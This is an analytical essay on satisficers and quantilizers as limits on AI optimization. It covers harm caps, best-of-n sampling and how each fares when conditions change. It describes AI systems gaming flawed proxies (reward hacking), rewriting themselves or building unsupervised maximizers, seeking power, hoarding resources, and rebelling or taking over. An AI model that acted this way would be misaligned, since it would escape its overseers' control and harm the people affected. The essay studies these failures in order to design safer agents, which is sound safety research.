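The best $q$ is about 0.045 before the change and 0.2 after it. Quantilizers at 0.01 and 0.2 start with the same guarantee, but the change ruins the one at 0.01 and barely affects the one at 0.2. A designer who expects ordinary actions to become more dangerous should therefore choose a larger $q$ than current conditions call for and accept a slightly lower guarantee until the change comes.

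Another option is to refresh the base distribution. If people still do the same job alongside the agent, they will notice the change and adapt, and their recent behavior makes a safer base. But a small $q$ requires a lot of data. To learn from 100 examples in the top 1%, the agent needs 10,000 recent demonstrations, and there may be none if the agent has replaced the people. The agent's own recent actions are a poor substitute, because a 0.1-quantilizer whose base is the output of another 0.1-quantilizer can take an action up to 100 times as often as the people did.

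### Many choices in a row

The same multiplication happens when an agent quantilizes each step of a longer task. With $q = 0.1$ at each of five steps, it can take a particular sequence of actions up to $10^5 = 100{,}000$ times as often as the base would. Suppose human buyers skip a small supplier on a random 10% of days, and five skipped days in a row would bankrupt the supplier. Human buyers would skip it for a whole working week about once in 100,000 weeks, while an agent that quantilizes each day's order at $q = 0.1$ could do so every week.

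To keep the overall cap at 10, the agent would need $q = 0.63$ at each of the five steps. Over 100 steps it would need $q = 0.977$, which is close to pure imitation. The multiplication matters only when harm comes from a combination of actions. If each skipped day harmed the supplier by the same amount regardless of the others, the expected total harm would still be at most ten times what people cause.

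Ranking complete plans instead of single steps keeps the cap at $1/q$ for the whole task, but lowers performance considerably. Suppose each of the five steps adds an independent, normally distributed score with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing at $q = 0.1$ gains an average of about 8.8 points over the base when applied to every step, but only about 3.9 when applied to whole plans.

A compromise is possible in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. Suppose each state $s$ has a hidden penalty and the base policy's average penalty is $\eta$. In the worst case, the whole penalty lies on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the base. The agent can guard against this by choosing the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

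$$E_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; \eta\, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_0(s)}$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward and $Z_\pi(s)$ and $Z_0(s)$ are the fractions of time that the agent's policy and the base policy spend in state $s$. If the largest ratio is 10, the agent spends at most ten times as long as the base in any dangerous state, however many steps the task has. An algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy of this kind in polynomial time, so the computation isn't much harder than ordinary planning.

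This approach works only if the states include whatever makes a combination of actions harmful, such as the number of days since the last order from the supplier. It also assumes that the transition probabilities, which determine how much time each policy spends in each state, are known and fixed. If they change, the agent may visit a dangerous state much more often than it planned.

A quantilizer that draws one complete policy keeps its cap as long as it follows that policy. If it responds to a change in the environment by drawing again, each new draw can multiply the cap by another $1/q$. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws once at the start and again after each of four changes is back at a cap of 100,000. It could avoid this by starting with a policy that already includes responses to possible changes, but its model would then have to include those changes.

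### An early test in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. The first is the car between two hills. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward for as long as possible, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy is the ordinary game score, but the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers and scores points indefinitely.

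Carey collected 901 human demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction $q$ and trained a neural network to imitate them. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers got high proxy scores but poor true scores in all three games. The robot, for example, learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in every game. On the robot task, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, though larger values of $q$ hardly helped. On the car and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

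Of the three games, the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee only in pinball, because the trick there can only lower the true score. A likely reason for the poor result is lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 for the robot. The theorems describe an ideal quantilizer that samples exactly from the top of the base distribution, and a network trained on four examples is a rough approximation of one. Carey's games also stayed the same throughout, so the results support the claim that quantilizers limit harm but don't test whether the limit survives a change in the environment.

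### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the closest thing to a quantilizer in wide use. A language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The chance that all $n$ responses fall below percentile $u$ of the base distribution is $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses this form in its analysis. The density never exceeds $n$, so best-of-$n$ has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

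Best-of-10 returns a response from the base's top tenth 65% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer always does. The average percentile is about 91 for best-of-10 and 95 for the quantilizer, as one would expect from Taylor's optimality theorem. Still, the two methods are similar enough that the failures of best-of-$n$ are informative about quantilizers with a small $q$.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 responses per question from a small Llama model and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the number of responses grew. To penalize atypical responses, they also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses, and used its prediction error as the penalty. The network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so the other two benchmarks in the table show how the penalty performs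 on unfamiliar tasks.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best result | Reward model, 512 responses | Reward model and penalty, 512 responses | Penalty alone, 512 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two less familiar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. This fits the idea that a weak proxy does more damage on unfamiliar tasks, where staying close to ordinary behavior is safer. But accuracy on both benchmarks was so low that many responses probably didn't follow the required answer format. The penalty favors responses in that format, so its gains may come from better formatting as well as better reasoning.

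With 512 responses, the cap offers little protection. It limits only failures that occur in fewer than about 0.2% of the model's ordinary responses, and a small model gets math problems wrong far more often than that.

Knowing the reward model's average *squared* error $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary responses gives a tighter limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a $q$-quantilizer's expected overestimate is then at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the limit is 1, while Taylor's limit would be 10 if the average hidden cost were also 0.1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the square root can't be improved much. It proves that, for any selection method, there are cases in which the method falls short of some other policy by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Here $C$ measures how strongly that other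 policy favors responses that are rare under the base, and for a $q$-quantilizer $C$ is $1/q$. Both limits are proportional to $\varepsilon$, so they double if a new kind of prompt doubles the reward model's typical error.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-$n$, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. If it rises and then falls, an algorithm can find the best $n$. In one of their experiments, the reward model was perfect except on the top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, softening the selection by the optimal amount gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response. When the reward model's scores were consistently at odds with true quality, the best setting was no selection.

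Their algorithm needs a one-time calibration against true rewards, perhaps from an expensive judge. After a change in the environment, the peak may move, and finding it again requires more true rewards. Huang and colleagues avoid the decline differently, with a selection rule that penalizes concentration on rare responses. Beyond a certain number of samples, drawing more no longer pushes the rule toward higher proxy scores. They proved that its performance doesn't deteriorate as the number of samples grows, and found the same in their experiments on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues consider the rule too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones.

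### Is a quantilizer an optimizer with a short output?

Some critics dismiss quantilizers as ordinary optimizers with limited output. On this view, a $q$-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, or about 20 bits when $q$ is one in a million. Few people would trust a superintelligent optimizer just because its messages are short, so these critics see no reason to trust a quantilizer either.

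The argument for equivalence is that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to short descriptions can each roughly match the other. Suppose the optimizer picks the best strategy that fits in 20 bits. If the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, this one has a probability of roughly one in a million, so a quantilizer that draws from the top millionth will do about as well. Conversely, a numbered list of a few million random draws from the base distribution will almost certainly include one from the top millionth, and an optimizer needs only a little over 20 bits to state its number.

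Both halves compare scores and leave out harm. In the second half, the optimizer chooses from a list of draws from the base, so it is a best-of-$n$ sampler with a similar cap. In the first half, the optimizer can choose any plan with a short description. Suppose a catastrophic plan scores highest, can be described in 20 bits, and would be chosen by a human once in $10^{12}$ decisions. The 20-bit optimizer chooses it every time. A quantilizer based on human decisions, with $q = 10^{-6}$, chooses it at most once in a million decisions.

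The equivalence depends on how one counts bits. The natural description length of an action with base probability $D(a)$ is $\log_2(1/D(a))$ bits. This gives a code built from human behavior, in which ordinary actions are short, bizarre ones are long, and the catastrophic plan takes about 40 bits. A quantilizer resembles a 20-bit optimizer in *that* code. The critics are right that $q$ gives no protection against a plan whose base probability is as high as $q$, but they would need to show that catastrophic plans are that common in the base, and short output alone isn't evidence of that.

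Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a small departure from the base can concentrate probability on an exploit that the base already produces fairly often, while a larger one may lead somewhere the evaluator is accurate. Short text can also have large effects. In one production system Wahi describes, a prompt edit that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

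### When the base is a model of people

The bits objection becomes more serious when the base distribution is a learned model of human behavior. In practice it nearly always is, because nobody has the full distribution of what a person would do in every situation. The cap then applies to the model's probabilities. If people never take a certain action but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it 10% of the time.

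*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why such gaps are likely after something new happens. The agent in the paper maximizes reward while keeping its total divergence from a base policy below a set limit. The base policy is an idealized Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about how trusted people act and gives simpler hypotheses more weight.

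For any hypothesis about these people, there is a twin hypothesis in which they act the same way until some event $E$ happens and pursue the agent's reward from then on. If $E$ and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, by $\Delta$ bits, and the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much weight. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. When $E$ happens, the imitator still assigns some probability to people now pursuing the reward above all else. The agent can therefore get almost the maximum reward with only a small, one-time divergence from the imitator.

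More training data rules out some events by making them familiar, but this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In a changing environment, simple unprecedented events keep occurring. For the grocery agent, one might be the first week without any deliveries.

The theorem is about a divergence budget, but it has a fairly direct implication for quantilizers. If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator assigns the reward-seeking policy a weight of at least about one in a million. If that is its actual weight, a 0.01-quantilizer over whole policies picks it at most about once in 10,000 draws, which is still some protection. A quantilizer with $q$ at one in a million gives no protection, and the critics' comparison with a 20-bit optimizer is fair.

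Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which served as both the base policy and the student in a text conversation. Their agent played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. It had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time.

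Another language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than that of the agent allowed 20 nats of divergence in 89% of comparisons, and better than that of the 10-nat agent in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a small divergence *per word* is little assurance of good behavior in a long task.

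These budgets are fairly generous. The bound Wahi gives for best-of-$n$, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is about 5.2 nats for 512 samples and reaches 10 only when $n$ is about 60,000. The experiment also doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event before it misbehaves. It does confirm that a learned imitator can make simple, inhuman behavior much more likely than it is among people, which is the step in the argument that matters most for quantilizers. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who kept answering with silence.

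Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which considers all the reasonably plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people do. The same reasoning would restore a quantilizer's cap, since an action could be at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is among the trusted people.

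The drawback is that the agent needs human help most just after the environment changes, because that's when plausible hypotheses disagree. In the idealized model, the probability of asking for help eventually shrinks toward zero, but this could take a very long time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its models could fail to account for the same possibility.

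## Would a satisficer become a maximizer, build one, or seek power anyway?

A limit on how hard an agent pursues its score helps only while the limit remains. An agent that can rewrite its own code could delete the limit, and one that can write other programs could hand its task to a program without one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argued that deleting the limit would be an easy way for a satisficer to do its job.

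### Armstrong's argument and the game show

The argument starts from an inequality between two worlds that differ only in what kind of agent they contain:

$$E[U \mid \text{a } U\text{-maximizer exists}] \;\geq\; E[U \mid \text{a } U\text{-satisficer exists}]$$

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, so replacing a satisficer with a maximizer can't lower the expected score, except, Armstrong allows, where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. Suppose a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximizer, which would do at least as well. The strategy may be complicated, while the rewrite may only require replacing "stop at the first option that scores at least $t$" with "keep the best option found." In that case, an agent that takes the easiest acceptable route will rewrite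 itself. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers write very good rules against such rewrites.

A reader of the post came up with a case in which the rewrite is necessary as well as easy. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally accepts the first offer that meets her target, so she will take the 9. Before the toss, her prospects are:

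- as a satisficer, $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 + \frac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$
- as a maximizer, $\frac{1}{2} \times 8 + \frac{1}{2} \times 10 = 9$

Only the rewrite meets her target.

The same thing can happen to any satisficer in fluctuating conditions. Suppose the grocery agent must average a score of 9, and good and bad weeks are equally common. The best it can do is 7 in a bad week and 12 in a good one. If it settles for 9 in good weeks, it averages 8 and misses its target, while a maximizer averages 9.5. The problem wouldn't arise if every week were the same. A changing environment therefore strengthens Armstrong's argument, at least for an agent whose target covers a long period but whose stopping rule applies to each decision separately.

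The agent can avoid the problem by choosing a complete policy in advance. Sally would then commit to turning down the 9 paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong replied that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer. That is true of Sally, because only one policy reaches her target. But another reader pointed out that an agent with several acceptable policies can still choose among them in its original way. For example, the grocery agent needs to score 11 in good weeks to average 9, and can stop there instead of going on to 12.

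### Permission is not preference

Some readers objected that the result depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally follows the capped rule, a prize of 10 counts as 9, so she expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. If she follows the probability rule, her chance of reaching 9 is one half either way. Armstrong agreed but replied that these agents are already maximizers, and he thought the remaining disagreement was about words.

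Another reader asked why an agent that already expects to meet its threshold would change anything. Armstrong replied that such an agent would never get anything done. In the cases that matter, the agent would miss its threshold by doing nothing and would meet it by becoming a maximizer. But it may also have an ordinary plan that meets the threshold, and the threshold rule doesn't favor becoming a maximizer over that plan.

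Arbital's *Other-izing* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building a successor that thinks as it does. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent stable in some respect if it would build *only* successors that think similarly in that respect. A paperclip maximizer has a stable goal because it would build only other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer would approve of any successor it expects to meet its threshold, including another satisficer or a maximizer.

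A satisficer that is permitted, but not required, to become a maximizer can still be dangerous if it revises itself often. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of dropping the threshold, and the resulting maximizer never restores it. After 300 revisions, there is a 95% chance that the threshold is gone. A changing environment probably makes this worse, because it gives the agent more reasons to revise itself.

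The threshold rule also permits waste. In Arbital's example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98 may use a second policy worth nothing up to about 3% of the time.

A reader of Armstrong's later post *Defining a limited satisficer* suggested breaking ties by having the agent consider plans roughly in order of effort and side effects. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would try the curtains early and would almost certainly stop before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. This is close to what people expect of a satisficer, but it requires a measure of effort under which writing a maximizer doesn't count as easy. Arbital compares the problem to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds a powerful AI to do the chores, since that takes only a limited amount of work. The ordering would have to count what the new program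 does after it is written, as well as the effort of writing it.

### Helpers that keep running

Designers could block self-modification by making the agent's code read-only, but this wouldn't stop it from building a maximizer elsewhere. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers this the more serious problem. Building a "minion" that gathers resources as hard as it can is often an effective way to reach a threshold. The satisficer is content once it has its 9 paperclips, but the minion may keep gathering resources unsupervised.

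The helper is also more exposed to change than its maker. A satisficer approves a helper based on the score it expects at the time of building. If conditions change later, the helper adapts in whatever way raises its own score, and the satisficer may have no reason to step in as long as its threshold is still met. A helper that isn't a maximizer can also do damage, and another reader gives the example of a self-copying machine that makes paperclips.

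A ban on building maximizers would have to define them, and the boundary is unclear. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of its environment toward a particular state. A route planner that returns the fastest route is in a sense a maximizer, and forbidding the agent to build one would make the agent much less useful without making anyone safer. Armstrong called it "very tricky" to write a rule against unleashing or becoming "a maximiser or something similar."

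### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer tries to keep its expected score between a floor and a ceiling, so it has no reason to become a maximizer itself if that would raise the score above the ceiling.

Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and then choose one of them as its score. Its behavior depends on where the band lies:

- With a narrow band around $1/2$, it can choose at random.
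- With a narrow band around $2/3$, it has to take the larger number essentially every time, because that is the highest average it can get.
- With a narrow band around $25/48$, it can take the larger number when both are above $1/2$ and choose at random otherwise.

The design interests Armstrong because the last policy doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural score. He doesn't offer the design as a practical one, but it shows that an agent can have a goal without being pushed toward maximizing it.

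Even with the ceiling, the agent could still become a maximizer or build one. If it can predict its score exactly, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a new score that is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it. Once there is any uncertainty, such an agent would always want to be a little more certain that its original score will fall inside the band. The band also constrains only the expected score. An agent that has to keep its expected number of paperclips between 9 and 11 could take a one-in-a-million chance of launching a maximizer that makes ten million, for an expected total of 10.

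The design also works badly when conditions improve. If a supplier improves and the expected total rises to 12, the agent has to waste or sabotage something to get back below the ceiling. In some cases it would prefer not to find out about the change, which is a bad trait in an agent that has to track a changing environment.

### Would a quantilizer delegate?

In reply to Armstrong's objection, MIRI argues that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer's limit applies to delegating as it does to any other act. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximizer would score.

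By the $1/q$ bound, if delegating to a maximizer has a base probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer delegates with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per choice. That rate is low, but a single delegation may be irreversible, and a long-running agent makes many choices. The table shows the worst case for a 0.01-quantilizer that makes 10,000 independent choices.

| Base probability of delegating | Highest probability per choice | Chance of at least one delegation in 10,000 choices |
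| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | No limit | 100% |

People who delegate once in a million choices have a 1% chance of delegating at least once in 10,000 choices. The quantilizer is therefore much safer than a satisficer that treats delegating to a maximizer as just another acceptable plan, but over a long deployment it can be much more likely to delegate than the people it imitates.

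The base probability of delegation can also rise if people begin to hand tasks to powerful AI agents. Once they hand over one task in a hundred, the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to delegate every time, and if those agents are good at the tasks, delegation may well rank in the top 1% by the proxy. This complicates the advice to refresh a quantilizer's base distribution when the environment changes, because people's recent behavior may include more delegation.

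Most of these handovers would presumably be to limited, supervised systems, not to unrestrained maximizers. But a designer who wanted to exclude the dangerous handovers from the base would again need a definition of a maximizer to identify them. Cohen and colleagues' result on imitators also suggests that a learned model of people may delegate more often than people do.

### Why most goals favor keeping options open

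Even if a satisficer never becomes or builds a maximizer, it might seek power, meaning the ability to bring about many different outcomes. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a theorem that covers both satisficers and maximizers. It extends an earlier result by Turner and other colleagues about optimal agents.

Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways, which Turner and Tadepalli treat as six relabeled versions of the same goal. The satisficer picks at random among the endings that score at least 3.

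| Score of the ghost ending | Number of relabeled goals | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |

The maximizer favors survival under four goals and death under two. The satisficer favors survival under two goals and is evenly split under the other four. It never favors death, which offers fewer options. With a threshold of 7, the satisficer would behave exactly like the maximizer.

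The general theorem concerns retargetability, meaning how easily a change of goal redirects the agent. Suppose each goal that makes an agent favor a small set of outcomes can be relabeled in $n$ ways that make the agent favor a larger set instead, and that no two of these relabelings lead to the same new goal. Then at least $n$ times as many relabeled goals make the agent favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2 because the ghost ending's score can be swapped with that of either fruit.

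The satisficer and the maximizer both survive two thirds of the time on average over the six goals. Because the setup is symmetric, any rule that looks only at scores and always picks something selects each of the three endings equally often across all relabelings. Picking an ending blindly gives the same average. If one ending involved shutdown and 999 required the agent to stay switched on, the average chance of staying on would be 99.9% under all of these rules. The tendency to stay on therefore comes from the share of outcomes that require it, and satisficing instead of maximizing does not reduce it.

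But choosing an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent needs competence to reach most outcomes. In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult adventure game, most of the situations an agent could be in after 1,000 steps lie outside the first room, so most goals about the final situation require leaving it. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, couldn't find its way out, so no change of goal could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore expect the tendency to seek power to grow.

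The theorem covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes and satisficers that choose uniformly among acceptable outcomes. It does not necessarily cover quantilizers based on human behavior, which can be biased toward modest outcomes, or satisficers that try low-effort plans first. In both exceptions, the restraint comes from the bias toward ordinary or easy plans.

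### From most goals to trained agents

The theorem counts goals but doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Turner (2022) predicts in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, which would make the count relevant to real systems. They add that the result is not a concern if the AI shares human interests, and that it doesn't apply if the AI's decisions can't be retargeted.

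In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that such counts are very weak evidence about a particular agent. He considers a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes another possible person, but the first person could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that they favor crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an agent that has learned imperfect values from a reasonable training process may have values very different from most of the reassigned ones.

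Thorstad's Dreamland problem is an objection to predicting an agent's behavior by counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so most relabeled goals favor entering it. If this describes real agents, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if real agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

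Dreamland would work for a satisficer that picks uniformly among acceptable outcomes. If shutdown and nine other outcomes meet its threshold, it shuts down 10% of the time. Replacing shutdown with 91 acceptable dream states would make it retire to Dreamland 91% of the time. This change divides shutdown into more outcomes without making it more attractive. A real satisficer's tendency to seek power will therefore depend on how its search divides up the options, which the theorem takes as given.

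An agent could also keep its options open without going nearly as far as disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank. Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, because the agent could have fewer others to interact with.

These objections are convincing reasons not to treat "most goals" as "most trained agents." But they don't support the idea that satisficing protects against power-seeking, because the defenses Thorstad describes, such as good training and values that count harm to others, would help a maximizer too.

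### Does expected change justify hoarding?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) shows that different agents want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 3 in 12, with the other nine at 1 in 12 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
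| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A capped-rule or probability-rule agent with a low threshold is easily satisfied, so it wants power mainly to guard against the few outcomes that would take it below the threshold. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximize expected utility unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious downsides. A low threshold makes an agent's prospects good in a stable environment, but this protection weakens as the environment becomes less predictable and outcomes below the threshold become harder to rule out.

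Some insurance is harmless. Suppose the grocery agent succeeds if its shelves don't run empty, and that with $k$ weeks of stock in reserve, they run empty only if the next $k+1$ weekly deliveries all fail. In a steady world, each delivery independently has a 10% chance of failing. In a changing world, there is also a 20% chance that the failure rate has risen to 50%.

| Weeks of reserve | Chance of empty shelves, steady supply | Chance of empty shelves, supply may have worsened |
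| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 1% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.6% |

A threshold-rule satisficer that requires a 99% chance of success needs one week of reserves in the steady world and four in the changing one. It has no reason to store more than four, though its rule would allow it. An agent on the probability rule would keep adding weeks as long as each one reduced the risk at all. A storage cost would limit this agent's hoarding more than its modest goal does. If each week of storage cost it as much as one percentage point of risk, it would stop at three, because the fourth removes only about 0.6 points.

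In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley and the ethicist William MacAskill propose training AIs so that each additional unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, people might be able to pay it not to rebel, because it would prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely large prize. The capped rule is an extreme case of these diminishing returns. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested that diminishing returns are also needed to stop an AI from finishing its task and then using up the world's resources to be sure it had measured the result correctly. They may not be enough by themselves, because such an AI would still want extra certainty if it gave up nothing by using the resources.

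Such payments have to remain reliable when conditions change. The proposal isn't meant for AIs that are nearly certain to succeed if they rebel, but in an unstable world a lower chance of success may be enough to make rebellion attractive. Suppose an agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. An AI that needs one payment this year has a 99% chance of getting it and should turn down a rebellion with an 80% chance of success. An AI whose goal requires fifty years of payments has only a 61% chance of getting them all, so the same rebellion looks better.

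A task that can be finished is safer for similar reasons. Once an agent has made nine paperclips, nothing can change the fact that it made them, but the paperclips can still be destroyed, so an agent that has to *keep* nine in existence has a lasting reason to guard them. Thornley expects risk-averse AIs to look hard for ways to "bank" what they have achieved. An AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 might launch some into space. This is less alarming than a takeover, but the AI would still need to acquire rockets.

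Designers can't avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's expectations. Armstrong considered a satisficer that must never let its expected score fall below the threshold. Once it reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because an agent that receives no new information never has to lower its expectations. Either action would make it useless as a guard against change.

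A satisficer that monitors the world may forcefully defend what it has achieved. A comment on *Defining a limited satisficer* points out that a satisficer does little while its score is safely above the threshold, but would use everything it has against an agent trying to lower that score. Armstrong wants to rule this out. In his account, a safe satisficer would not effectively help a maximizer of its score or effectively resist a minimizer of it. A grocery agent built this way wouldn't fight a rival that set out to empty its shelves. It would be safer for everyone else but less robust, because some changes in its environment would make it fail.

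## What happens when the target can no longer be met?

A threshold that is easy to reach when a designer sets it may be impossible to reach a year later. Suppose the grocery agent has to score at least 80 a week, and several of its ordering plans reach that score. Then fuel prices jump, and even the best plan scores only 50. The threshold rule doesn't specify what to do then. Theorems about satisficing often assume that a good-enough option always exists, so they don't cover this case.

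### When nothing is good enough

The simplest fallback is to take the best plan available, which makes the agent a maximizer while the bad conditions last. An agent using the capped rule does this automatically, since $\min(U, t)$ equals $U$ whenever $U$ is below $t$. An agent using the probability rule gambles instead, and would risk bankrupting the chain for a 5% chance of scoring 80.

An agent that keeps searching until a plan appears to meet its target may do worse than a maximizer. Suppose the target is 80, every plan is now worth 50, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The agent will accept a plan only if it overestimates that plan by at least 30, which happens about once in 740 plans. On average, it overestimates the plan it accepts by about 33, whereas a maximizer that compared 100 plans would overestimate its choice by only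 about 25. The error does no harm if all the plans are equal, but it could do a lot of harm if the most overestimated plans are also the most damaging. The agent also makes this search just after a change, when its estimates are probably at their worst.

Agents that learn by trial and error have a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule that values each option $i$ by its share of past trials, multiplied by its surplus or shortfall against the threshold $S$:

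$$\text{value}_i = \frac{n_i}{N}\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried the option, $N$ is the total number of trials and $\bar r_i$ is the option's average reward. If an option beats the threshold, each trial makes it more attractive and the agent settles on it. When the threshold is too high for any option to meet, each trial makes the chosen option less attractive, and the paper shows that the agent never stops switching.

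With a threshold of 80 and two options that average 50 and 40, the values balance when the agent picks the better option 57% of the time. With a threshold of 1,000, it picks almost at random, while with a threshold of 45, it would settle on the better option. The constant switching is also a safety problem, because with a threshold of 80, even an option that averages 0 would get 27% of the trials against one that averages 50. It is less clear that people react this way, as *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* notes that recent reviews challenge the common belief that high aspirations make people explore more.

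When conditions improve, the agent settles for too little. If a new supplier makes a score of 120 possible, an agent whose current plan scores 80 has no reason to look for a better one. This mostly hurts performance, but improved conditions can also lead to harm. If cheaper deliveries add 30 points to every plan, a careless plan that used to score 60 rises to 90 and becomes acceptable.

### Thresholds that follow results

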